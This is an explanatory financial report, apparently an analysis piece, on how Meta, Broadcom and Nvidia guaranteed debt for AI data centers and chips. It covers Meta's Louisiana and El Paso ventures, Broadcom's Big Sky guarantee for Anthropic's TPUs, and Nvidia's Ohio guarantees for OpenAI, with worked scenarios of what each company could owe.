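Meta announced the Texas venture on 28 July 2026, nine months after the Louisiana deal. In March it had approved a plan to transfer data center assets, probably in El Paso, to an outside party for joint development. The assets had a book value of $1.48 billion and were mostly land and unfinished construction. By early May, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan were arranging a package of roughly $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan for New Data Center Deal* (2026).

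BlackRock's funds own 80% of the Texas venture and Meta owns 20%. BlackRock agreed to put in about $4.9 billion of cash at closing, and Meta agreed to contribute assets worth about $2.3 billion and take out about $1 billion. Meta said it would receive the $1 billion to bring the stakes to 80% and 20%, which supports reading the $3 billion in Louisiana as a refund too.

The borrower is Sopaipilla Investor. Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026) describes it as a holding company owned by BlackRock, and its bonds as amortizing notes that mature in November 2048. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reports that Sopaipilla was also expected to raise $1.3 billion of equity and earn $300 million of interest. As in Louisiana, this funding is more than the 80% owner's share of the development cost ($11.2 billion), presumably to cover interest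 during construction.

| | Louisiana | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl's funds | BlackRock's funds |
| Borrower | Beignet Investor | Sopaipilla Investor |
| Capacity | about 2 gigawatts | about 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Bonds | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Rating at issue | A+ | A+ |
| Bonds mature | 2049 | November 2048 |
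| First space ready for Meta | 2029 | 2028 |
| Lease terms | 4 years, renewable to 20 | 4 years, renewable to 20 |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | about $28 billion | about $13 billion |
| Length of guarantee | 16 years | 16 years |

The El Paso guarantee has the same trigger and payment formula as the Louisiana one. Its threshold is lower relative to the development cost, at about 93% compared with about 104% in Louisiana. The difference matters little to the lenders because both thresholds start slightly above the debt.

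If the leases begin in late 2028, Meta can first leave in late 2032. If the debt and the threshold fall at the pace assumed for Louisiana, by then the threshold will be about $11.5 billion and the debt about $11.1 billion. With the campus worth half the threshold, Meta would pay just under $5.8 billion, and the venture would raise the same amount by selling the campus. Together, the two sums would repay the bondholders in full.

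In the two examples combined, Meta would owe about $18 billion if it left both campuses at the first opportunity and each had lost half of its guaranteed value. That would be a serious loss even for Meta, though less than half of the $41 billion that the guarantees contribute to the $70 billion total.

The El Paso bonds are rated one notch below Meta itself. The DESK reports that the rating agency attributed the gap to "the absence of a direct asset pledge". A holding company issued the bonds, but a separate venture owns the campus, so the bondholders can't simply seize the buildings and sell them. They depend on the venture passing money up to the holding company.

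### Why Meta didn't just borrow the money

Meta cites flexibility as its reason, writing in its quarterly report that the Louisiana venture "provides strategic optionality" as AI markets and technologies develop.

This gives Meta an advantage over a tenant with a single 20-year lease. If that tenant left in 2033, it would still owe 16 years of rent, or about $49 billion at the initial rate, although it could recover some of that by subletting. Under the guarantee, Meta would pay at most about $25 billion on the assumptions above, and less if the campus kept any of its value.

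The deal's advantage over Meta issuing its own bonds is much harder to see. If Meta had borrowed the $27.3 billion itself on the same repayment schedule, in 2033 it would owe $24.2 billion and own a campus worth $12.4 billion, leaving it $11.8 billion short. Under the guarantee, it pays $12.4 billion to leave. Meta bears nearly the whole fall in value either way, but under the guarantee it owns only 20% of the campus and would get only a fifth of any gain. The private partner carries the debt, but Meta has taken back most of the risk about the campus's value. For this deal, Capacity, a trade publication on digital infrastructure, is therefore only partly right to describe the partner as carrying "the debt and the residual value risk".

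The structure mainly keeps $27 billion of borrowing from counting as Meta's own debt. S&P accepted that treatment because the leases give Meta enough freedom to leave, according to IFR. Findvalue23 argues that Meta split the 20 years into four-year periods so that rating agencies wouldn't classify the lease as debt. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reports that Meta's auditor, EY, also accepted the accounting but identified it as a critical audit matter.

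Oracle's experience suggests why a company might pay to keep debt off its balance sheet. Oracle raised about $43 billion of debt in its 2026 fiscal year, mostly in its own name, and S&P cut its rating to BBB-, one notch above junk. Capacity contrasts Oracle's borrowing with Meta's approach. The comparison is imperfect because S&P also cited Oracle's dependence on a few customers, and Clifford Chance lists an Oracle-backed campus in Michigan among the deals structured like Hyperion. Meta is also far more profitable and could have carried another $27 billion of debt more easily.

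Meta may also have had a simpler reason for using a separate borrower. It was about to sell $30 billion of ordinary bonds, and the separate borrower let it also reach insurers and other long-term lenders. Some of them may already have held as much ordinary Meta debt as their limits allowed.

Flexibility is probably only part of the explanation, because Meta chose to own the much larger expansion of Hyperion outright and can't hand that part back to a landlord if it needs less computing power. Moody's analysts quoted by IFR also say that having many leases reduces a company's flexibility, particularly if the industry changes quickly.

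The extra interest is small for Meta. A gap of about 1.1 percentage points on $27.3 billion adds almost $300 million a year at the start, a little more than Meta's operating profit for one day in the first quarter of 2026. Over the life of the bonds, the extra interest totals nearly $5 billion if Beignet repays them as assumed above. Beignet owes this interest, but Meta bears most of the cost because its rent has to cover it.

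The same choice may have cost more in El Paso. Capacity treats the debt sale there as a sign that lenders had begun to demand higher yields on AI debt, including the debt of Meta's vehicles. Meta had seen what the structure cost in Louisiana nine months earlier and still used it again.

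## What has Broadcom guaranteed for Anthropic's chips?

Broadcom has promised to pay lenders up to $29 billion if Anthropic stops paying rent on a large batch of AI chips. The lenders committed about $35 billion in June 2026 to buy the chips, in a deal known internally as Big Sky. Unlike Meta, Broadcom can't put off a payment by renewing a lease.

### How the deal came about

According to its quarterly report, Broadcom arranged on 8 June 2026 for the investment firm Apollo to "take on certain agreements" to buy racks of AI chips and lease them to a customer. The wording suggests that Broadcom had arranged the purchase and found the customer before it found anyone to pay for the racks. Apollo took over the spending, but Broadcom kept much of the risk that the customer would default.

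Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, set up the SPV that owns the racks, as Quartz (2026) reported. Blackstone was the other main investor, and Apollo and its partners sold about half of the debt to others. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its rent pays the interest and principal on the loans.

The lenders release the money in stages. The research group Epoch AI expects about 16 of them over a little more than a year, as racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Broadcom's exposure grows at the same pace. So in August 2026, when bond investors were worrying about the $70 billion of guarantees, most of Broadcom's $29 billion share was for racks that hadn't been delivered yet.

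Broadcom (2026) announced the financing on 9 June and named Anthropic, Apollo and Blackstone, but didn't mention its own guarantee. Its quarterly report then disclosed the amount of the guarantee but called Anthropic "a customer". The newsletter writer capefearadvisors matched the two documents in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* and noted that press estimates of $30 billion to $31 billion were close.

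### The chips, and Google's part

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google and Broadcom develop together. Broadcom's quarterly report mentions only "custom AI accelerators designed by us". But on a June call with investors, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Broadcom was providing Anthropic with over one gigawatt of "TPU-based compute" in 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. That matches the capacity Big Sky pays for.

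Accounts differ on who sells the racks to the SPV. Capefearadvisors says the SPV pays Google. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says that for a later order of 3.5 gigawatts, Google sells the hardware to Broadcom, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google makes money from the sale either way, and capefearadvisors puts Google's stake in Anthropic at roughly 14%.

The racks are going to five sites that Fluidstack rents from developers such as TeraWulf. Google backs part of that rent but hasn't guaranteed Big Sky's debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the five sites' debt at about $15.2 billion, none of which is in the $70 billion.

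Fluidstack's rent money comes from Anthropic, so one default could trigger both Google's and Broadcom's guarantees. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can then take over the lease of the building. Google could end up with the building and Broadcom with the racks inside it. They would have good reason to cooperate, since the racks are probably worth much more installed and running than in a warehouse.

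Google is also a possible buyer, since it runs TPUs in its own data centers and could use repossessed racks. But a seller with only one or two serious buyers won't get a good price, especially if those buyers have spare capacity.

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips as well as TPUs, and says this mix makes it more resilient. If it came to prefer the other chips, it would still owe rent on the TPUs for the rest of the five years, so switching suppliers alone shouldn't trigger Broadcom's guarantee.

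### Who lent what, and at what price

The SPV's $34.5 billion of debt is split into three layers, or tranches. The SPV also has a small amount of owners' money, close to $800 million according to press reports quoted by capefearadvisors.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasury yields | Yes |
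| A2 notes (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Owners' money | about $0.8 billion | None fixed | No |

Broadcom's guarantee is capped at $29 billion, which covers nearly all of the $30 billion of senior notes and none of the junior ones. The $1 billion gap probably doesn't leave senior lenders exposed. Anthropic will start paying rent on the first racks long before the last ones arrive, so the outstanding senior debt may never reach $30 billion.

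Broadcom describes its guarantee as covering the customer's lease obligations, and the rent has to repay the loans as well as cover the interest. The guarantee is therefore broader than The Paypers reports, which is that Broadcom covers interest payments if Anthropic falls short.

The difference in interest rates between the A2 and B notes gives a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. Investors wanted 2.75 percentage points more to lend without it, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit because the A2 notes are also repaid first, which alone would have lowered their rate.

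The B notes are fairly weak evidence for Epoch AI's further claim that investors will lend on Anthropic's credit alone. They make up 13% of the debt, and their buyers wanted a much higher rate even with the racks as collateral. Broadcom backed the other 87%.

### If Anthropic stops paying

After a default, Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease or have the racks sold. The money from a sale goes first to the senior lenders, then to the junior lenders, and last to the owners. If the sale doesn't fully repay the senior lenders, Broadcom covers their shortfall up to its cap.

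Suppose Anthropic defaulted at the worst possible time, with $29 billion of senior debt and all $4.5 billion of junior debt outstanding:

- If the racks sold for $31 billion, the senior lenders would get all their money back and the junior lenders would lose $2.5 billion. Broadcom would pay nothing.
- If they sold for $20 billion, the junior lenders would lose everything and Broadcom would pay $9 billion.
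- If they were worthless, Broadcom would pay the full $29 billion. The senior lenders would lose money only if Broadcom couldn't pay.

The racks cost about $35 billion, and at that point a fall of only about 17% in their value would make Broadcom start paying.

Broadcom's position improves as Anthropic pays rent. The table below estimates how much each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted later. The estimates assume that the racks cost $35 billion and all arrive together, that the SPV repays each layer in five equal annual payments (using the A2 rate for A1), and that the racks sell at market value. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

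| Years before default | Senior debt left | Junior debt left | Racks lose 25% a year: junior loss | Racks lose 25% a year: Broadcom pays | Racks lose 40% a year: junior loss | Racks lose 40% a year: Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

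If the racks lost a quarter of their value each year, the junior lenders would absorb the whole loss. At 40% a year, Broadcom would pay, but never more than $6.4 billion. It would lose close to $29 billion only if a default came early and hardly anybody wanted the racks. Those two things could happen together. Stefan Hepp points out in the Chicago Booth article that if several large AI labs failed together, many used chips would reach the market at once and push prices down.

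Taking over the lease would let Broadcom spread the cost over time. On the same assumptions, the rent has to be at least $8.2 billion a year, or about $2 billion a quarter. Broadcom (2026) reported free cash flow (the cash left after running the business and buying equipment) of $13.7 billion for the quarter to 2 August. At that rate, it could pay Anthropic's rent for years without finding another tenant.

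If Broadcom took over the lease, the full rent would include about $1.1 billion a year for the junior lenders, whose debt it did not guarantee. Broadcom would probably take over the lease only if it expected to find a new user for the racks, and would otherwise sell them. The junior lenders therefore have a strong interest in which remedy it chooses.

### Can Anthropic pay the rent?

Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, about five times its level five months earlier. The estimated rent for Big Sky is about 17% of the May figure.

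Big Sky is only part of what Anthropic has agreed to pay. Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion of five-year TPU leases, according to 财联社's *Anthropic上市文件披露：博通将提供最高420亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Spread evenly, that is about $25 billion a year, or more than half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May. Some of the capacity arrives only from 2027, which gives Anthropic time to increase its revenue, but it has to keep growing or find the money elsewhere.

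Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and warned that it might never become profitable, according to 杨 in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*, on Wallstreetcn. The loss is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay rent next year, because it is several times any plausible revenue for those six months and so probably includes large non-cash accounting charges.

The interest rates Anthropic's lenders charge are more informative. Big Sky's junior notes carry 8.5% interest, and Broadcom's own loan carries 9%. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares, or to bring in another lender to do so. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes pay for chip rent and that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic drew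 the full amount and let the interest build up for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

The loan could cover about a third of Anthropic's TPU lease commitments. It makes a default less likely in the next few years, because Anthropic can pay some of its rent with borrowed money. But a default would cost Broadcom more, because it could have to pay the SPV's lenders while holding notes that Anthropic couldn't repay. Once Anthropic is paying part of its rent with Broadcom's money, lenders can learn less from punctual payments about how Anthropic is doing.

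The loan also might not be available in an emergency. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that some defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and restrict its use of the $42 billion. Broadcom has some protection because Anthropic paid cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more.

Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic acknowledges Broadcom's double role creates potential conflicts of interest. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at Rothschild, called the arrangement a concentrated bet on whether the two companies can earn enough to support all the financing. Broadcom's April filing on the 3.5-gigawatt order describes Anthropic's use of that capacity as "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

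### From $35 billion to $370 billion

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone presented Big Sky as the first deal on a larger platform called AI XPV. They want the platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bank of America strategists estimated that the platform could have $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029, according to 龙, who doesn't give the strategists' assumptions. For comparison, Big Sky has $30 billion of senior debt for slightly more than 1 gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts on the same terms would need up to $600 billion.

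The SPVs would already have repaid some of that by mid-2029. If the racks arrived at a steady pace from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, the average batch would be 21 months old by then. With equal instalments over five years, the SPVs would have repaid about 35% of the debt, leaving $390 billion. That is close to $370 billion, which suggests that, if the platform roughly meets its target, the $370 billion is the debt outstanding on one date and the total borrowed would be much higher. The outstanding debt would be higher if deliveries started slowly and surged in 2028, and lower if the racks were cheaper.

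The $370 billion may be close to the amount Broadcom would guarantee, but it isn't an estimate of that amount. At Big Sky's ratio of senior to junior debt, $370 billion of senior debt would come with about $55 billion of junior debt, for a total of about $425 billion. If Broadcom gave the same guarantee every time, which it hasn't committed to do, its maximum exposure would be around $358 billion, more than five times the $66.7 billion it owed on its own borrowings in May 2026.

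Broadcom gave a similar promise in October. Its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a second SPV, which will buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic with deliveries from 2027. This time the announcement mentioned the guarantee. Broadcom supports an amount equal to the first-lien debt (the debt with first claim on the equipment), but the companies didn't disclose how large that debt is.

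Three weeks earlier, when the deal was expected to raise $60 billion, Wallstreetcn put the senior debt at $42 billion and the junior debt at $18 billion in a headline. (This $42 billion is separate from Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic.) If the senior debt stayed at about that size, Broadcom's two guarantees would total about $71 billion. Broadcom alone would have guaranteed as much within about ten weeks of the Bloomberg report as Meta and Broadcom together had in August, although the two guarantees may not peak at the same time.

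On those numbers, the second deal is somewhat safer for Broadcom for a deal of its size. Junior lenders would supply 30% of the debt, compared with 13% in Big Sky, so they would absorb more of any fall in the equipment's value before Broadcom had to pay. But they may be harder to find. According to the same headline, the sale of the junior debt had to wait for Anthropic's share sale.

More deals seem likely. Another Wallstreetcn headline from October reported that Broadcom planned to raise $30 billion of debt for OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Broadcom has also committed to buying $128 billion of goods through 2028, nearly all of it tied to TPUs. Broadcom may have to pay for the hardware itself if it can't find investors to take over those purchases, and a guarantee is one way to attract investors.

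The sales at stake help explain why Broadcom accepts the risk. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 fiscal year and $230 billion the year after, according to 财联社, and Anthropic should be its largest customer for computing capacity in 2027. *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, by Campbell and Pau, had already described the Big Sky guarantee as a risky way to increase demand.

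### Bank of America's doubts and Broadcom's position

Bank of America cut its view of Broadcom's credit to "neutral" in August because of concern about debt risk, Wallstreetcn reported on the 11th. That view is its analysts' advice to bond investors and is separate from Broadcom's credit ratings, which Moody's and S&P assign.

In October the same bank helped arrange the senior debt in the $63 billion deal. A bank's analysts and dealmakers work separately, but one bank can also reasonably like that debt and be wary of Broadcom's ordinary bonds. The SPV's senior lenders have Broadcom's promise, while holders of the ordinary bonds get nothing from it and, after a default, would depend on a company that had just taken on a large new bill.

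Tan publicly presents the financing as a sign of strength. He said in October that the second deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth". The deal shows that lenders are willing to lend with Broadcom's support, but not how much support Broadcom can afford to give.

Broadcom signed the Big Sky guarantee five weeks after its quarter ended on 3 May, so its report for that quarter discloses the guarantee as a later event. Among the risks to its business, Broadcom warns that such backstops "could increase our fixed obligations" and reduce its financial flexibility. It also warns that it may need new financing if its cash runs short, and might not get it on acceptable terms.

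Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash in May and could borrow another $7.5 billion under an existing credit line. Together that is slightly less than the $29 billion cap, but the exposure won't peak until most of the racks are in service, and by then Broadcom should have generated a lot more cash. It could probably pay for Big Sky alone even if the chips were worthless. Several guarantees on the scale of the October deal would be much harder to cover, particularly if Anthropic's failure also left Broadcom without its largest customer.

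## What has Nvidia guaranteed, and is it part of the sum?

The $70 billion includes none of Nvidia's guarantees. By the end of August 2026, Nvidia had disclosed guarantees worth up to $108.5 billion, more than Meta's and Broadcom's combined. Nearly all of that comes from one set of guarantees to the owner of an Ohio campus that OpenAI will rent. Nvidia announced them two days after the Bloomberg report.

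The plan that unsettled bond investors a week earlier is separate. It aims to raise more than $500 billion for Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia has said only that it might guarantee part of that.

### The $500 billion plan

On 10 August, Nvidia (2026) announced memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. A memorandum of understanding sets out what the parties intend to do but usually doesn't bind them, and these still needed final agreements. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said he had approached only these six firms and none had turned him down (Gillespie, 2026). Apollo and Blackstone had financed Broadcom's Big Sky deal two months earlier.

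The firms would set up "platforms", pools of outside investors' money that Nvidia's customers could use to pay for chips and data centers. Nvidia intends them for AI labs, cloud companies and other businesses that can't borrow enough, or cheaply enough, on their own. The equipment would serve as collateral. Rigsby reports in *Nvidia and Wall Street Launch a $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Financing Push* that borrowers would use designs Nvidia specifies, so that another operator could take over after a default. The parties hadn't yet settled interest rates, borrowers or dates.

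Fortune described the plan as a way to limit Nvidia's own risk and keep it off the company's balance sheet. The six firms would decide for themselves whether each project was worth financing. The $500 billion is Nvidia's target for what all the platforms together might raise over time, not an existing fund or money promised to any one customer.

### What "up to 25%" could cost

Huang said in a statement on Nvidia's blog that the company would decide project by project whether to offer a guarantee, in the form of "a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25% of an opportunity".

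Nvidia's guarantees would reach $125 billion, a quarter of $500 billion, only if it supported every project at the full rate and all the guarantees peaked at the same time. The table shows how much the maximum depends on details Nvidia hasn't settled or disclosed. The last two rows assume the platforms lend $100 billion a year for five years and borrowers repay each loan in five equal annual instalments.

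| Assumption | Most Nvidia could owe at one time |
|---|---|
| Nvidia supports 25% of all $500 billion | $125 billion |
| It supports half the projects, at an average of 15% | $37.5 billion |
| An "opportunity" is the whole project, and the platforms pay for only 80% of it | $156 billion |
| The limit is 25% of each original loan | $120 billion |
| The limit is 25% of the debt still owed | $75 billion |

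In the last two rows, outstanding debt peaks at $300 billion, and a limit of 25% of that is $75 billion. If Nvidia instead fixes the limit when it signs each guarantee, the limit stays at $25 billion per loan until the borrower owes less than that, so repayments reduce Nvidia's exposure much later.

Pinsent Masons understood the terms to mean that Nvidia promised only that the chips would keep 25% of their original value. If so, Nvidia appeared far from having to pay in 2026, judging by its own evidence. The price of a one-year rental of an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

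Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, called the support "in a certain sense, a price cut" that doesn't appear in Nvidia's chip prices, according to Webull's *'Bond King' Jeff Gundlach Compares Nvidia's $500 Billion AI Financing Push*. Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips with the full 25% support and expects to pay, on average, a tenth of the $2.5 billion maximum. The expected cost is $250 million, the same as a 2.5% discount. A discount would reduce Nvidia's revenue immediately, while the cost of a guarantee may come years later or never.

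Nvidia can afford this guarantee if it covers only chips. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to 26 July, so selling $10 billion of chips would earn it about $7.5 billion in gross profit, three times the most it could have to pay. The comparison is less favorable if the "opportunity" also includes buildings and power, because Nvidia would then be guaranteeing things that other companies sell.

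### Why the plan drew attention to the $70 billion

Bloomberg's report appeared five days after Nvidia's announcement. Nvidia was proposing residual value support on a new scale, with a theoretical maximum nearly twice the $70 billion, but it had no signed contract to show investors. To see how such support works in practice, they had to look at the deals Meta and Broadcom had already done.

In its statement, Nvidia described 25% as "substantially lower than other compute-financing arrangements" but didn't name any. The obvious comparison is Broadcom's guarantee, which covers up to about 83% of Big Sky's debt.

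The critics were partly the same people, too. Jeffrey Gundlach runs DoubleLine, where Mariya Entina is a portfolio manager. The Next Web's *Jeff Gundlach says making AI chips an asset class* (2026) reports that, in remarks about Nvidia's plan, he objected to using chips of "unknown life" as collateral for long-term debt.

### The Ohio guarantee

On 17 August, Nvidia (2026) announced "credit support" for the PORTS campus in Pike County, Ohio, a redevelopment of a closed uranium enrichment plant and the land around it. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the data centers and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. In exchange for the support, the campus will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively.

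OpenAI was already an investor in SB Energy, its future landlord, and Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the company. Nvidia will therefore be a part-owner of the landlord as well as the supplier and the guarantor.

The announcement didn't include an amount. Nine days later, Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report that the guarantees could total $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. These are the same "$105bn of residual value guaranties" that Cape Fear Advisors analyzed in September in *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (2026). Both descriptions give the same amount and include the unusual provision that the guarantees end when the tenant earns a credit rating.

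The guarantees support what the industry calls land, power and shell, which means the site, its electricity supply and the buildings but not the computers in them. The total is about $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with a budget of about $14 billion for Meta's 1-gigawatt campus in El Paso. Nvidia's figure is higher partly because it includes power and transmission costs. Nvidia also counts only the electricity available to the computers, so a campus it rates at 1 gigawatt may be larger than Meta's.

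Nvidia can choose to support roughly another 3.75 gigawatts at the site. At the same rate, that would add about $93 billion.

Nvidia also has large sales at stake. Barclays estimates that each gigawatt requires $35 billion of computing equipment, so the first 4.25 gigawatts would require about $149 billion. If Nvidia supplied all of it at its usual margin, its gross profit would be about $112 billion, slightly more than the most it could lose on the guarantees. OpenAI would probably also replace the chips several times in 20 years.

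The Ohio guarantees don't cover those chips, and somebody still has to finance them. If one of the new platforms financed them and Nvidia supported 25% of the cost, Nvidia could have another $37 billion at risk on the same tenant.

### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia published a form of the contract, titled "Residual Value Guaranty", with its quarterly report. Each data center lease has its own guarantee. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes under the lease, Nvidia becomes liable once the landlord has the right to end the lease and intends to do so. Nvidia can prevent this by making the missing payments itself.

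If it doesn't, it has a period to check the landlord's claim and can then choose what happens:

- It can take over the lease, or name another company to do so.
- It can have the landlord look for a new tenant.
- It can have the landlord put the property up for sale.
- It can let the lease end.
- It can put off the decision for up to a year, if it makes certain payments in the meantime.

Nvidia redacted the payment formula, but the visible terms include a "Guaranteed Minimum Value" and the net proceeds of a sale, so the payment is probably the difference between them. If the minimum value of one data center were $11.7 billion, a ninth of the total, and it sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $4.7 billion. Meta would owe the same kind of payment in Louisiana, but a default triggers Nvidia's, as in Broadcom's deal.

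Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio ends automatically if OpenAI terminates its lease in a way the lease allows, so SB Energy's lenders need to know what exit rights OpenAI has. In Louisiana, by contrast, Meta may have to pay if it declines to renew its lease.

Nvidia's guarantee is one of several protections against a default. The tenant is an OpenAI affiliate, and the tenant's parent company also guarantees its obligations. When the landlord pursues Nvidia, it generally has to pursue that parent and any insurance claims at the same time. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, although Nvidia warns that it may not recover them in full. If OpenAI were insolvent, Nvidia might recover very little.

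The guarantee also ends if OpenAI's credit rating rises to a level that Nvidia redacted. This makes sense for Nvidia, which was lending its credit to a tenant without a strong rating of its own. But the form has no visible provision to revive the guarantee if OpenAI later lost the rating, so the lenders would be relying on OpenAI for the rest of the 20 years. The guarantee lasts longest if OpenAI's credit stays weak, which is also when Nvidia is most likely to have to pay.

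### How the exposure builds up

Nvidia owed nothing under the Ohio guarantees in August 2026 and could not owe anything before 2028. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins. SB Energy is building in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in early 2028. The guaranteed amount then falls over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent.

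The exact schedule isn't public. This rough estimate assumes nine equal phases that open six months apart from mid-2028, with each guarantee falling evenly to zero over 20 years. Nvidia's exposure would be about $12 billion at first and $55 billion by mid-2030. It would peak at around $95 billion in mid-2032, when the last phase opened, and not reach $105 billion because the earlier guarantees would already have shrunk. Ten years later, it would still be $42 billion.

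Broadcom's exposure on Big Sky should be gone long before then. The Ohio guarantees therefore have a default trigger like Broadcom's and last even longer than Meta's guarantees.

### Why the August sum left Nvidia out

The omission is mostly due to timing. Bloomberg published its report on 15 August, Nvidia announced the Ohio deal on the 17th, and the $105 billion figure became public on the 26th. With Ohio included, the same count at the end of the month would have been about $175 billion.

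Nvidia had some older guarantees that Bloomberg could have counted. They cover the data center rent of certain AI cloud companies if those companies default. Nvidia's maximum exposure was $3.5 billion in July 2026, almost unchanged since January, and the cloud companies had set aside $712 million in escrow to cover part of it. Bloomberg may have left these guarantees out of the $70 billion because they cover rent at several companies, whereas each of its three deals involved a large, specific borrowing. They are also small enough to be lost when a much larger total is rounded.

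### The $530 billion headline

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gives a much larger number. The commitments and guarantees in Nvidia's quarterly report add up to almost exactly that amount, but only about a fifth of that is guarantees.

| Commitment or guarantee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion |
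| Cloud services for Nvidia's own research | $29 billion |
| Future data center leases for its own use | $25 billion |
| Investments in other companies | $25 billion |
| Equipment and infrastructure | $8 billion |
| Agreements to buy AI cloud companies' unsold capacity | $36 billion |
| Future data center leases it expects to pass to others | $20 billion |
| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' rent | $3.5 billion |
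| Ohio guarantees | $105 billion |
| Total | $530.5 billion |

More than half of the total is for memory, manufacturing and other supplies that Nvidia needs to make its products. If demand holds up, it will sell those products at a profit.

The $36 billion of agreements with cloud companies is closer to a guarantee. A cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment and tries to rent out the computing power, and Nvidia agrees to buy whatever capacity the company can't rent out, typically for six years. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, and Nvidia may get a share of the revenue from those customers. For a bank lending to the cloud company, the agreement works much like a promise of at least some rental income. The $20 billion of leases carries a similar risk for Nvidia, because it has to keep them if it can't find anyone to take them over.

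Including those two items, Nvidia had about $165 billion at stake in supporting other companies' data centers, compared with $108.5 billion of formal guarantees. The larger figure probably better reflects what Nvidia could have to pay if demand for computing fell, though the items differ too much to treat their total as a single worst case.

### Could Nvidia pay?

Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities in July 2026, a little over half of the $105 billion Ohio maximum. Its operations had generated $74.4 billion in the previous six months. At that rate, they would generate $105 billion in about eight and a half months. The guarantees also build up over several years, which gives Nvidia time to save.

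A slump would make this harder. Nvidia expects to owe about $107 billion on its other commitments in its 2029 fiscal year, when the first Ohio guarantee should begin. Most of that is for supplies, and Nvidia can cancel or reschedule only some of the orders. If its customers stopped buying, it could be paying for parts it didn't need while covering OpenAI's rent.

OpenAI's failure would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia says a "meaningful amount" of its revenue comes from one "AI research and deployment company", probably OpenAI, which rents computing power from Nvidia's customers.

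### Huang's departure and the reported pullback

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, as Lichtenberg reported. Within a week, investors were asking whether Nvidia would keep supporting its customers' borrowing.

Kress said that OpenAI would get the Ohio guarantee only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This was probably a clarification, as the article presents it, because Nvidia had already disclosed in August that the guarantees would generally start with the leases and that SB Energy first had to meet conditions for having the buildings ready. The published contract also contains a redacted condition on when each guarantee takes effect, and Kress may have been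 describing that condition.

Her explanation still matters to anyone lending to SB Energy, because the guarantee mainly protects against a tenant that moves in and later stops paying. If OpenAI can't raise the money to equip a building, the guarantee for that building may never start. The contract defines a payment for termination before the building is ready, but Nvidia redacted how it works. In Louisiana, by contrast, Meta owes full rent even if construction is late.

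There is little evidence of a wider pullback. *Nvidia's financing pullback puts the AI debt boom in the spotlight* (Mark, 2026), a post on a markets blog, cites sharp falls in the bond prices of CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies that depend on outside financing. The falls suggest that lenders had become less sure of Nvidia's help, but they don't show that Nvidia had withdrawn any. The post doesn't identify a canceled guarantee or an announced change of policy.

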